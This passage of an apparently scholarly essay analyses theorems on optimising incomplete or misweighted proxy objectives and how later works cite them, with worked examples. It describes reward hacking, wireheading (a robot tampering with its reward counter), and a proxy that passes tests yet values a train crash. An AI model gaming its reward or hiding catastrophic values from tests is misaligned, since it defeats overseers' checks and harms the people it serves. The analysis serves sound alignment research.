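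The example of speed (x) and quiet (y), where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and true utility is x + y, shows the weakness of the compactness assumption. The robot ends at about (4.25, 0), which is worse than a start at (3, 3) but better than one at (2, 2). From (2, 2), quiet reaches its floor of 0 before the damage outweighs the gain in speed. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether true utility falls overall, which also depends on the starting point and the floors.

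Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require a low floor in Theorem 2, but they write in a caption that giving the robot one fixed proxy "reliably leads to the human actor losing utility, compared to the initial state". The start at (2, 2) is a counterexample to the caption's claim.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Neth replaces x + y with

σ(x + y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)),

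which always lies between 0 and 1. Every state then has a utility of at least 0, so the states that are affordable and at least that good are simply all the affordable ones. These don't fit into any box, because the cost function alone lets attributes fall forever. Compactness therefore fails. Yet σ ranks every state exactly as x + y does. The best feasible state is still (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of about 0.9987. A robot that starts at (3, 3), where utility is 0.9975, still ends at (4.25, 0), where it is 0.9859.

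Theorem 2 still holds. Compactness is the right condition for unlimited loss, which a utility function with a lower bound can't produce. Neth objects that people can suffer serious harm without unlimited loss, so they need another way to tell when a proxy will hurt them. He adds that unbounded utility functions cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

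Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that every feasible state that maximises true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. Under Theorem 1, the robot ends with every unmentioned feature at its floor, so it can't end in a best state. The condition guarantees only that the final state is suboptimal, and that state may still be better than the starting one.

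*Actual Balance* requires that some feature the proxy omits starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy therefore eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

The last row of the table adapts another of Neth's examples. Quiet uses eight times as much of the resource as before, so the constraint is 2ˣ + 8 × 2ʸ ≤ 20, and speed counts double in true utility. The best plan then has no quiet, and a robot that maximises speed will choose the same plan.

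| Case | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance | Result of maximising speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at (3, 3) | holds | holds | holds | worse than the start |
| Start at (2, 2) | holds | holds | fails | better than the start, but not the best |
| Start at (3, 3), bounded utility | fails | holds | holds | worse than the start |
| Expensive quiet | holds | fails | fails | the best feasible state |

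Actual Balance holds in exactly the two cases where the robot does harm, partly because the condition is close to the conclusion itself. By Theorem 1, quiet ends at its minimum. Under Actual Balance, every state with quiet at its minimum is worse than the start, so the robot does harm. The remaining question is whether real situations satisfy the condition.

Neth thinks many do, because the world is already "at least somewhat well-rounded". His example is a university department that counts publications. The department may do well to accept slightly less significant papers if it gets many more of them, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all. He also appeals to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to remove a fence before finding out why it was put up.

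This is persuasive for the department but less so in general, because Actual Balance rules out any compensation. In the toy model of fragile values, where true utility is the sum of the square roots of a hundred components, forgetting autonomy gave a total of about 99.5. If people start with all hundred components at equal levels, Actual Balance holds only if they are already using more than 99 of the 100 available units of resources. If they use 90, the total is about 94.9, and an AI that ignores autonomy and uses all 100 units leaves them better off by this measure. Where true utility is the *minimum* of the components, Actual Balance holds from any start at which every component is above zero. So whether a proxy does harm again depends on which trade-offs people would accept.

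Neth could also have made a weaker assumption. The robot ends with *every* unmentioned feature at its minimum, so it is enough to assume that all such states are worse than the starting state. For example, a firm might get by without quiet or without healthy drivers, but not if it lost both.

The new conditions need less precise information about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, which may have gaps. Compactness can change when the numbers change but the ranking doesn't, as it did with σ.

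If the utility numbers are meaningful, they can also measure how much is lost by optimising a proxy. Neth calls the gap in true utility between the best feasible state and the robot's final state the *ideal proxy loss*. For speed and quiet it is about 2.4, which is the most utility it would be worth giving up to learn the true utility function and maximise that instead. The *actual proxy loss* compares the final state with the starting state. It is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

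### Can people just change the proxy?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a robot can reach the best state if the human keeps naming the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the others fixed. Neth doubts that this helps, partly because the human would need to know true utility to find the sensitivities, an objection a referee had also raised. He adds that any attribute may need to enter the proxy at some point, so the human must be able to measure all of them, but people use proxies because they can't measure every attribute. The result also assumes compactness, which excludes bounded utility.

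The last of these doubts is the easiest to answer, because replacing x + y with σ(x + y) multiplies all the sensitivities in a given state by the same positive number, which preserves their order. The human would name the same attributes at every check, and the robot would reach the same state. The measurement difficulties remain, and they are serious for something like community well-being, which the recommender system's designers left out because it was so hard to measure.

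Neth suggests a more modest policy that he calls "chill optimization". People let the system maximise a proxy, stop it when true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. In the recommender example, the designers would stop soon after the total passed its peak of 20. The policy isn't guaranteed to find the best state, and true utility may fall from the first step.

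It also fails if the damage takes a long time to appear, as it did for the owner of Wiener's bottle factory. If true utility falls for another reason, such as a natural disaster, stopping the system could make matters worse. The system also has to let people switch it off, a problem Neth considers easier to solve than finding the ideal proxy for every state.

### When a correlation breaks

People sometimes use a proxy that they don't value in itself because it usually accompanies something they do value. Neth cites Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2025) for proxies of this kind. He notes that the proof of Theorem 1 never uses the assumption that true utility rises with every attribute, and needs only the proxy and the cost to do so. The theorem therefore also covers a case where people care only about x and the robot maximises only y.

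Suppose three researchers have 10, 20 and 30 hours a week, and each spends half of them writing more papers and half making the papers good. Those who write more papers also write better ones, so the number of papers looks like an excellent measure of quality. If the department then rewards only the number, all three will put every hour into writing more, and quality will fall to its minimum. Number and quality were correlated because some researchers had more time than others, even though each researcher always had to trade one off against the other.

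*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the general lesson that people should test a proxy under the selection pressure it will face, and adds that not every proxy becomes harmful. This pressure can also arise without training. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Khalaf and colleagues found related failures in 2025 when a system generated several answers and picked the one with the highest score.

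### Leaving nothing out

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including every attribute people care about isn't enough to avoid the trouble attributed to omissions. The paper builds on the 2020 model and cites Neth's discussion of it. Its *tradeoff proxy* rises with each of these attributes, but it may exchange one for another at a different rate than people would.

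An earlier result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) had already suggested that small differences matter. They called a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. According to Cross and colleagues' summary, they found that essentially no pairs of proxy and true reward functions meet this condition. A simple case shows why. If true utility is x + y and the proxy is 2x + y, then raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1.5 raises the proxy by 0.5 but lowers true utility by 0.5. However, an optimiser may not end up making such a change, even though it is possible.

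Cross and colleagues call a proxy *η-catastrophic* if optimising it ever harder is certain to bring the average true value down to η or lower, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation. Assuming that the feasible set is bounded, they prove in Theorem 6.1 that an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the *Pareto frontier*, where no attribute can rise without another falling, has a true value of η or less.

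Their example is an AI agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It has been trained to value the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Expensive ingredients make customers happier but allow fewer meals. By the theorem, some tradeoff proxy is highest at the end of the frontier where the agent serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero.

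A proxy can reward satisfaction and still be highest when there is none. Let m be the number of meals in hundreds and q be satisfaction, with m² + q² at most 100 and neither below zero. If the owner values m + q, the best state has both at 7.07, for a total of 14.14. The proxy m + q³/1000 rises whenever q rises, but when q is low the increase is too small to offset the lost meals. The proxy is highest at m = 10 and q = 0, where true utility is 10. A proxy that left out satisfaction would have led to the same state.

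That proxy is rather contrived, and a more natural mistake does less damage here. If the agent counts meals double and maximises 2m + q, it ends with about 8.94 hundred meals and a satisfaction of 4.47. The total is 13.42, only 5 per cent below the best.

But the curved frontier helps a great deal. Suppose instead that m + q can be at most 10 and the owner values √m + √q, so the best plan has 5 of each. An agent that maximises 1.01m + q then serves only meals, because a meal is always worth slightly more to it than the satisfaction it gives up. A one per cent error in the weights reduces satisfaction to its minimum and the owner's true utility by 29 per cent. Cross and colleagues also stress that their result depends heavily on the shape of the feasible set.

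If the proxy includes every attribute, the agent ends on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can be raised without lowering another. At the parcel firm, it would raise politeness to 5, whereas a robot that maximises only speed could leave politeness at any level. The outcome also can't be worse than the lowest true value on the frontier. For a tradeoff proxy to produce the worst of *all* feasible states, the feasible set must contain a state that is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other. Cross and colleagues call this possible but "not terribly natural". It can't happen in the 2020 model if there is more than one feasible state, because the worst state there has every attribute at its minimum, and a tradeoff proxy would always prefer another state.

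### The needle in the test

Cross and colleagues also study proxies that agree with people about nearly everything. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible settings. People value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. An agent could agree with them on the first three settings but value the crash at 1.0. It would pass a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and would then cause the crash.

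They prove that if the number of states is finite and people consider none of them perfect, any tolerance large enough to allow one disagreement also allows a catastrophic proxy. Twenty on/off switches, for example, have more than a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about just one of them can be catastrophic. More tolerance is safe if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then also get all of those wrong.

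If states vary continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists for every nonconstant human value function and every positive tolerance. The proxy is roughly the human value function with a thin spike added where that function is lowest. Random tests will probably miss the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

Cross and colleagues write that they have shown only the existence of catastrophic proxies, "not that they are likely to come about", and that the proxy they construct for continuous states isn't particularly natural. Estimating how likely catastrophe is would require a probability for each value function that training might produce. They consider assuming that training favours simple functions, but the estimate would then depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

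Theorem 2, from 2020, shows that under its conditions every proxy that leaves something out is bad, whereas Theorem 6.1, from 2026, proves only that some proxy that leaves nothing out is bad. Designers therefore cannot assume that a complete proxy will be good, but Theorem 6.1 does not establish how often complete proxies are bad.

### Less than the best, but not the least

Wang and Huang assume a shared budget and reach a weaker conclusion than the minimum claim. Their agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent behaves as if it gave weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the evaluation and the remaining weight to what its designer wants. They prove that unmeasured qualities get no more effort than the designer would want, and usually less.

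Suppose there are two equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The designer would like it to spend 50 on each. If the evaluation measures only the first quality and λ is 0.5, the agent spends 80 on the first and 20 on the second, and the total value falls from 14.1 to 13.4. At λ = 0.9, it spends about 99 and 1. The unmeasured quality gets nothing only at λ = 1, which the model excludes. An agent that has learned some of its designer's values therefore still puts some effort into unmeasured qualities, but less than the designer would like.

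Wang and Huang present this as an application of Holmström and Milgrom's work on employees, and they don't cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. They also claim that the designer always loses something, and that cases where the agent abandons a quality only strengthen their conclusions. They overlook the case that Minimal Balance rules out, where the best plan already gives no effort to the unmeasured quality because it matters too little to be worth any. In that case, an agent that ignores the quality is following the best plan, so the designer loses nothing.

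They also argue that the harm grows as agents use more tools. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so ten tools may involve 55 qualities and a hundred tools 5,050. If the evaluation covers five qualities per tool, its coverage falls from 91 per cent to 10 per cent. That arithmetic is convincing, but it doesn't follow from the model that the harm must grow. With square roots, equal weights and λ = 0.5, the loss is about 6 per cent when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, and about half of one per cent when it covers one in a hundred. When so small a share is measured, the agent mostly follows the values it has learned. For the harm to grow, λ would also have to rise, or the few measured qualities would have to become more rewarding to the agent.

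### How much would a safe objective have to contain?

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's preferences a fixed objective must contain if a very capable agent is to maximise it without catastrophe. Their analysis doesn't divide the world into attributes. Their Theorem 1 gives a minimum number of bits, which is the product of two factors. One measures how hard it is to pick out acceptable outcomes. The other is 1/p. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these averages. The second factor arises because an acceptable outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

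The size of the result depends on the inputs. If the threshold for catastrophe is 0.5 and the benchmark for an agent with an arbitrary goal is 0.01, the first factor is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is no obstacle. If p is one in a trillion, it needs at least about 290 gigabytes. For their coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

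The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem therefore sorts outcomes into groups and gives every outcome in a group the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this needn't help, because a whole group may be no easier to attain than a single member. Their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments. If one group is "the lights stay on" and a capable agent could achieve that somehow in half of all environments, the minimum falls to about 5 bits. That might not be enough in practice, but the theorem would no longer show that a safe objective is out of reach.

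They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It concerns an agent whose behaviour may move only a limited distance from that of an agent that knows nothing about its environment or people's preferences. However little information the designer can supply, some objective and amount of optimisation together do better than the ignorant agent, unless all the available policies are equally good in the real environment. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right amount.

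## How is the claim cited, and do the citations match what was shown?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell were the first to summarise their 2020 theorems. Under Theorem 2, if a problem is compact and some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum, optimising the proxy brings true utility down to any chosen level. Some parts of their paper state this result more fully than others, so a reader who stops early gets a different claim from one who reads the proof.

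### How the 2020 paper sums itself up

According to the abstract, under certain conditions overall utility becomes "arbitrarily low" if a robot indefinitely optimises "any incomplete proxy objective". The abstract therefore keeps the claim conditional, and the word "indefinitely" shows that the loss comes in the long run.

But "any incomplete proxy" is too broad, because Theorem 2 covers only continuous proxies that rise with every attribute they include. Suppose the parcel firm tells its robot to keep speed (x) at exactly 2 and scores it by −(x − 2)². This proxy leaves out quiet (y), but the robot gains nothing by making more noise once speed is at 2. Under the usual limit, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, quiet can then stay at any level up to 4, and lowering the minimum allowed level gives the robot no reason to be louder.

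"Arbitrarily low" also needs care, because the loss is limited once the floors are fixed. Theorem 2 gets below any given level only by lowering a floor, which the abstract doesn't mention.

According to the introduction, the main result identifies conditions under which "any misalignment is costly". People who work on AI safety also use "misalignment" for objectives that include everything, but with bad weights, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply to those. Cross and colleagues needed a separate theorem for these objectives, and it proves only that some of them are harmful.

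The caption to the paper's first diagram says, without any conditions, that a fixed proxy "reliably" leaves the human worse off. The section on remedies also opens without conditions, saying that giving a robot an incomplete objective and leaving it alone "yields undesirable results". But the discussion after the proof of Theorem 2 says only that "there are cases where we can guarantee" overoptimisation, and it explains the conditions of compactness and a low floor. A reader who looks at the diagram and skips the proof will come away with the stronger claim.

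The practical advice also gets firmer. According to the abstract, the results identify "a theoretical scenario" where some interactivity is desirable, but according to the broader impact statement, the incentives of real-world systems "need to be plastic and dynamically adjust". The conclusion calls the results, together with other research on harm from shallow measurement, "strong evidence" that useful AI depends on managing the gap between people's goals and the digital representation of those goals. Studies of actual harm can support that claim, but the theorem adds support only for systems that meet its conditions, and the paper doesn't check whether any do.

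Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more cautious in how they cite earlier work. They cite Russell and Norvig's textbook, Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell's 2019 book for the view that misspecified goals "can lead to undesirable results", which claims only that such results are possible. Russell wrote or co-wrote six of the 36 works in their reference list, but the list doesn't include his Edge comment. Anyone who calls Theorem 1 a proof of Russell's sentence is therefore making a comparison that the paper doesn't make.

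### Russell's sentence beside the theorem

Neth carefully separates Russell's claim from the theorem. A footnote quotes Russell in full to explain the intuition behind the two-premise argument. In the main text, Neth states the theorem and asks what would justify the second premise.

Russell's sentence doesn't quite match the argument. Russell says unconstrained variables "often" go to an extreme, which could be high or low, whereas in the theorem every unmentioned feature goes to its minimum. Russell also adds the condition "if one of those unconstrained variables is actually something we care about", which the 2020 model doesn't need because true utility depends on every attribute in the model. These differences would matter if Neth used the quotation as evidence, but Neth uses it to give the intuition behind the theorem, so the two don't have to match exactly.

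Neth also reports that Theorem 2 requires a low floor, but restates the theorem in a weaker form. In the original, *each* unmentioned attribute has some level such that a floor below it guarantees the loss. Neth states only that *some* unmentioned attribute has such a level. Suppose the parcel firm leaves out quiet and the drivers' health, and only health can get extremely bad. The original theorem guarantees a severe loss if health's floor is low enough. Under Neth's wording, the attribute with such a level might be quiet, and the theorem would then not guarantee a loss for this firm.

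Neth is slightly unfair to the 2020 paper in one place. He quotes it as saying that "we can guarantee" overoptimisation under the theorem's assumptions, and objects that true utility might not fall. But the original sentence is about "cases where" one can guarantee this, and the paper mentions the low floor soon afterwards. His objection is fair to the caption but less fair to that sentence.

### A summary of a summary

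Cross and colleagues describe the 2020 result as "conditions under which all proxies that are missing one attribute are catastrophic". They don't name the conditions, which is reasonable in a short review of earlier work, and readers can at least see that the result depends on some.

The word "catastrophic" is more misleading, because they later define a catastrophic proxy as one that takes true value to its lowest possible level in the limit. The robot that maximises speed doesn't do that. It ends with quiet at zero and speed at about 4.25, while the worst feasible state has both at zero. In the 2020 model, the robot never ends in the worst state if there is more than one feasible state, because some proxy attribute always ends above its minimum. A reader who applies the later definition to the earlier clause will think Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved something their model rules out.

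Cross and colleagues also write that the 2020 model is "mirroring" Yudkowsky's essay on fragile values. The comparison is fair, since both divide human value into components and cover what happens when one is missing. But the 2020 reference list contains nothing by Yudkowsky, so "mirroring" shouldn't be taken as evidence that his essay influenced the model.

Their account of Neth is more misleading. They report that he found the work insightful but thought it considered too few types of proxy. Neth does mention this limitation, but he also calls the proxies in the model "worth studying". They omit his main criticism, which questions compactness, the central condition of the theorem.

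### Quotations that lose their surroundings

In 2022 someone entered Russell's sentence in a competition for AI safety arguments. The entry consists of the sentence and his name, and stops before the line about the genie and King Midas. It keeps the qualifiers "often" and "may" but leaves out Russell's point about resources. Without that point, a reader's only reasons to believe the claim are Russell's authority and perhaps the notation. A phrase like "k<n" can make a sentence look like a theorem, although Russell gave no proof.

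An online encyclopaedia's article on AI alignment shortens the quotation further, to "A system [...] will often set [...] unconstrained variables to extreme values". Russell was writing about variables that are not in the objective, but the first cut removes the words about an objective that depends on only some of the variables. Without them, "unconstrained" seems to mean "without a limit", and the article encourages this reading by introducing the quotation with the statement that omitting implicit constraints can cause harm. That reading fits the case of the engineer who forgot to set a minimum thickness, which differs from Russell's because thickness was in the engineer's objective.

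*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) accurately quotes the whole passage, including the stories. It uses the passage to explain the *outer alignment problem*, the difficulty of conveying a goal to an AI system without losing anything important. One of the names it lists for this type of problem is *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward.

Its own example, an AI that cleans up plastic bottles from a beach, shows why wireheading is a different problem from the one in Russell's sentence. If the reward is the number of bottles collected, a robot might dig up turtle nests to reach buried bottles. That damages something the reward leaves out, which is Russell's problem. A robot that tampers with its bottle counter can earn a perfect score without collecting any bottles. Adding turtles to the objective would help with the first robot, but the second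 could tamper with the measure of harm to turtles too.

### The theorem in a legal argument

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article on whether states have an international obligation to regulate AI, cites the 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in a footnote, together with a book chapter by Ibo van de Poel. The citation supports the general point that when people program a machine to optimise a specific goal, it is "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate the unintended consequences". The article calls the stories of the paperclip maker and the AI that implants smiles "cartoon stories", but says that the general point they illustrate holds.

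The article states none of the theorem's conditions, but it claims much less than the theorem. It says that unintended consequences "might" follow. This is the possibility claim, which needs neither compactness nor a low floor.

Another mismatch concerns how hard it is to predict what the robot will do, which the 2020 model assumes rather than proves. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the robot as a black box and write that, beyond increases in proxy utility, "the human has no idea how the robot will behave". They then prove that if the robot's path settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. Anyone who knows those attributes and their lowest values can therefore predict that part of the outcome.

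One possible defence of the article's citation is that people may not know what they have left out. Somebody who has never thought about salt can't predict that a diet will contain too much of it. The 2020 paper supports that argument only by assuming that nobody can give the robot a complete list.

Marklund and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for the remedy of limiting how much an agent optimises. The paper's recommender example supports this remedy, because true utility rises before it falls. The theorems support it only under the further assumptions behind Theorem 3, such as that the robot is efficient and changes the world slowly.

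Marklund and colleagues also summarise their main theorem in a way that is easy to misquote. They write that a sufficiently capable agent will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an "astronomical" number of bits. But the minimum number of bits in the theorem can be modest or enormous depending on the inputs, so "astronomical" is partly a judgement about real environments. They add that the result formalises Goodhart's law, which they quote in its familiar form, with no conditions.

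### Twelve works compared

The table puts these citations beside some of the earlier reactions to Russell's comment. Its twelve works are a non-random sample, and only four date from 2025 or 2026. Works that discuss the claim at length are easier to find than passing mentions, and are probably more careful.

| Work | Source cited | Use | Strength | Conditions or reasons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
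| Forum repost of the comment, 2014 | Russell | Introduces AI risk | Tendency | Resource argument |
| Reading group on *Superintelligence* | Russell | Describes perverse instantiation | Tendency | None |
| AI Impacts | Russell | Quotes him on the risk | Tendency | Resource argument |
| Armstrong's post on variance | Russell | Asks when the claim holds | Tendency, in doubt | Adds a condition: unusual values in the objective |
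| *AGI is likely to be cautious* | Russell | Disputes the claim | Tendency, rejected | Adds a condition: perfect knowledge |
| Competition entry, 2022 | Russell | Slogan | Tendency | None |
| Encyclopaedia article on AI alignment | Russell | Explains side effects | Tendency in the quotation, possibility in the introduction to it | None |
| *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* | Russell | Explains outer alignment | Tendency | None |
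| *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* | 2020 paper | Supports a general danger | Possibility | None |
| Marklund and colleagues | 2020 paper | Points to a remedy | Makes no claim of harm | None |
| Cross and colleagues | 2020 paper | Reviews earlier theory | Closest to unlimited loss | Mentions conditions without naming them |
| Neth | Both | Intuition and theorem | Tendency for Russell, minimum and unlimited loss for the paper | All, including the low floor |

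People tend to quote Russell's sentence word for word, so they usually keep his "often". Russell himself was less careful in 2022, when he wrote of what is needed "to assure catastrophe". His argument about resources is more easily left out, because it isn't part of the sentence. That is a pity, because a regulator who remembers the argument can start with whatever competes with the objective for money, land, energy or attention, rather than trying to check every unmentioned variable.

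Of the four works that cite the 2020 paper, only Neth's states the low-floor condition, which is the one most easily left out. The omission has done less damage than it might have, because the other three don't use the theorem to claim that a particular system will cause unlimited harm. The strongest wording about the theorem is in the 2020 paper's own caption.

Citing the theorem for a weak claim can also mislead readers. A single coherent example is enough to show that an incomplete objective can go badly, but a reader who sees a mathematical paper cited may reasonably think the danger has a firmer basis than that. The reader also won't learn from the footnote what the theorem assumes.

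The 2020 model assumes a true utility function that puts every state of the world on one scale. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such functions can neglect values that have no common measure. If they are right about quiet and the drivers' health, for instance, there may be no fact about how much of one makes up for losing the other.

This objection doesn't affect Theorem 1, because its proof uses only the proxy and the cost, so a robot that maximises speed still reduces quiet to its minimum. It does affect Theorem 2, which is about the level of true utility, because no such level exists without a common scale. Neth deals with part of the problem by showing that compactness doesn't depend on which of the usual equivalent scales one picks. His result still assumes that people can compare the states, and he explicitly sets aside the difficulty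 of combining different dimensions of value.

### The same warning from stories and practice

Many current texts make the point with an old story. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates badly specified rewards with Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse forgets to tell the broom to stop after the first bucket. It attributes the problem to "the law of unintended consequences" and credits Russell's 2019 book with a clever solution.

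Russell's 2014 comment also uses the apprentice, but the story doesn't fit his sentence well. Mickey asks for water and gets too much because his instruction has no upper limit. A target of one bucket would have saved him, even if the instruction didn't mention the furniture. King Midas fits better because he asked for gold and lost his food and his daughter, which his wish didn't mention.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses Midas as its example and draws the moderate conclusion that specifying desirable goals "appears to be a fundamental and difficult problem". It also proposes a safeguard that blocks an action if, under any plausible interpretation of the safety rules, the action is too likely to break them. This would help where the rules are ambiguous. If a rule forbids "harm" and it is unclear whether noise counts, the safeguard also checks the action against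 the reading on which it does. It offers less protection when the rules omit something entirely, because if no plausible reading covers noise, making noise doesn't break them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has perhaps the most careful general wording of the claim from 2026. It says that stronger optimisation of a proxy doesn't always reduce performance on the real target, and that the effects depend on "the measure, feasible choices, and environment". The mention of feasible choices is especially welcome, because the objective alone couldn't determine what would happen to the parcel firm's insulation or the colour of its vans. To predict the effects in a particular system, a reader would still need to find out all three.

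*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about training language models on people's judgements of their answers, describes over-optimisation as what happens when optimising the proxy makes the true objective "get better, then get worse". The curve in the recommender example has the same shape. Because this is a definition, it doesn't show how often the true objective gets worse.

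The proxy here is the score from a *reward model*, a program trained to predict which answers people will prefer. According to the book, even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how well the chatbot serves its users. The 2020 theorems may not apply here, because they require a score that leaves out something people care about. A reward model's input is the whole answer, so its score may take clarity, politeness and length into account but weight them wrongly. Such a score is closer to the proxies that Cross and colleagues studied.

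To apply the 2020 theorems to a chatbot, one would have to find something that users value and the score doesn't depend on. An example might be whether advice still looks good a month later, since people who rate answers in a controlled setting can't wait that long. But the score might depend on this indirectly, because sound advice often reads differently from bad advice. One would also have to show that the chatbot can raise its score by making the advice worse, because if better advice earned higher ratings, training would improve both.
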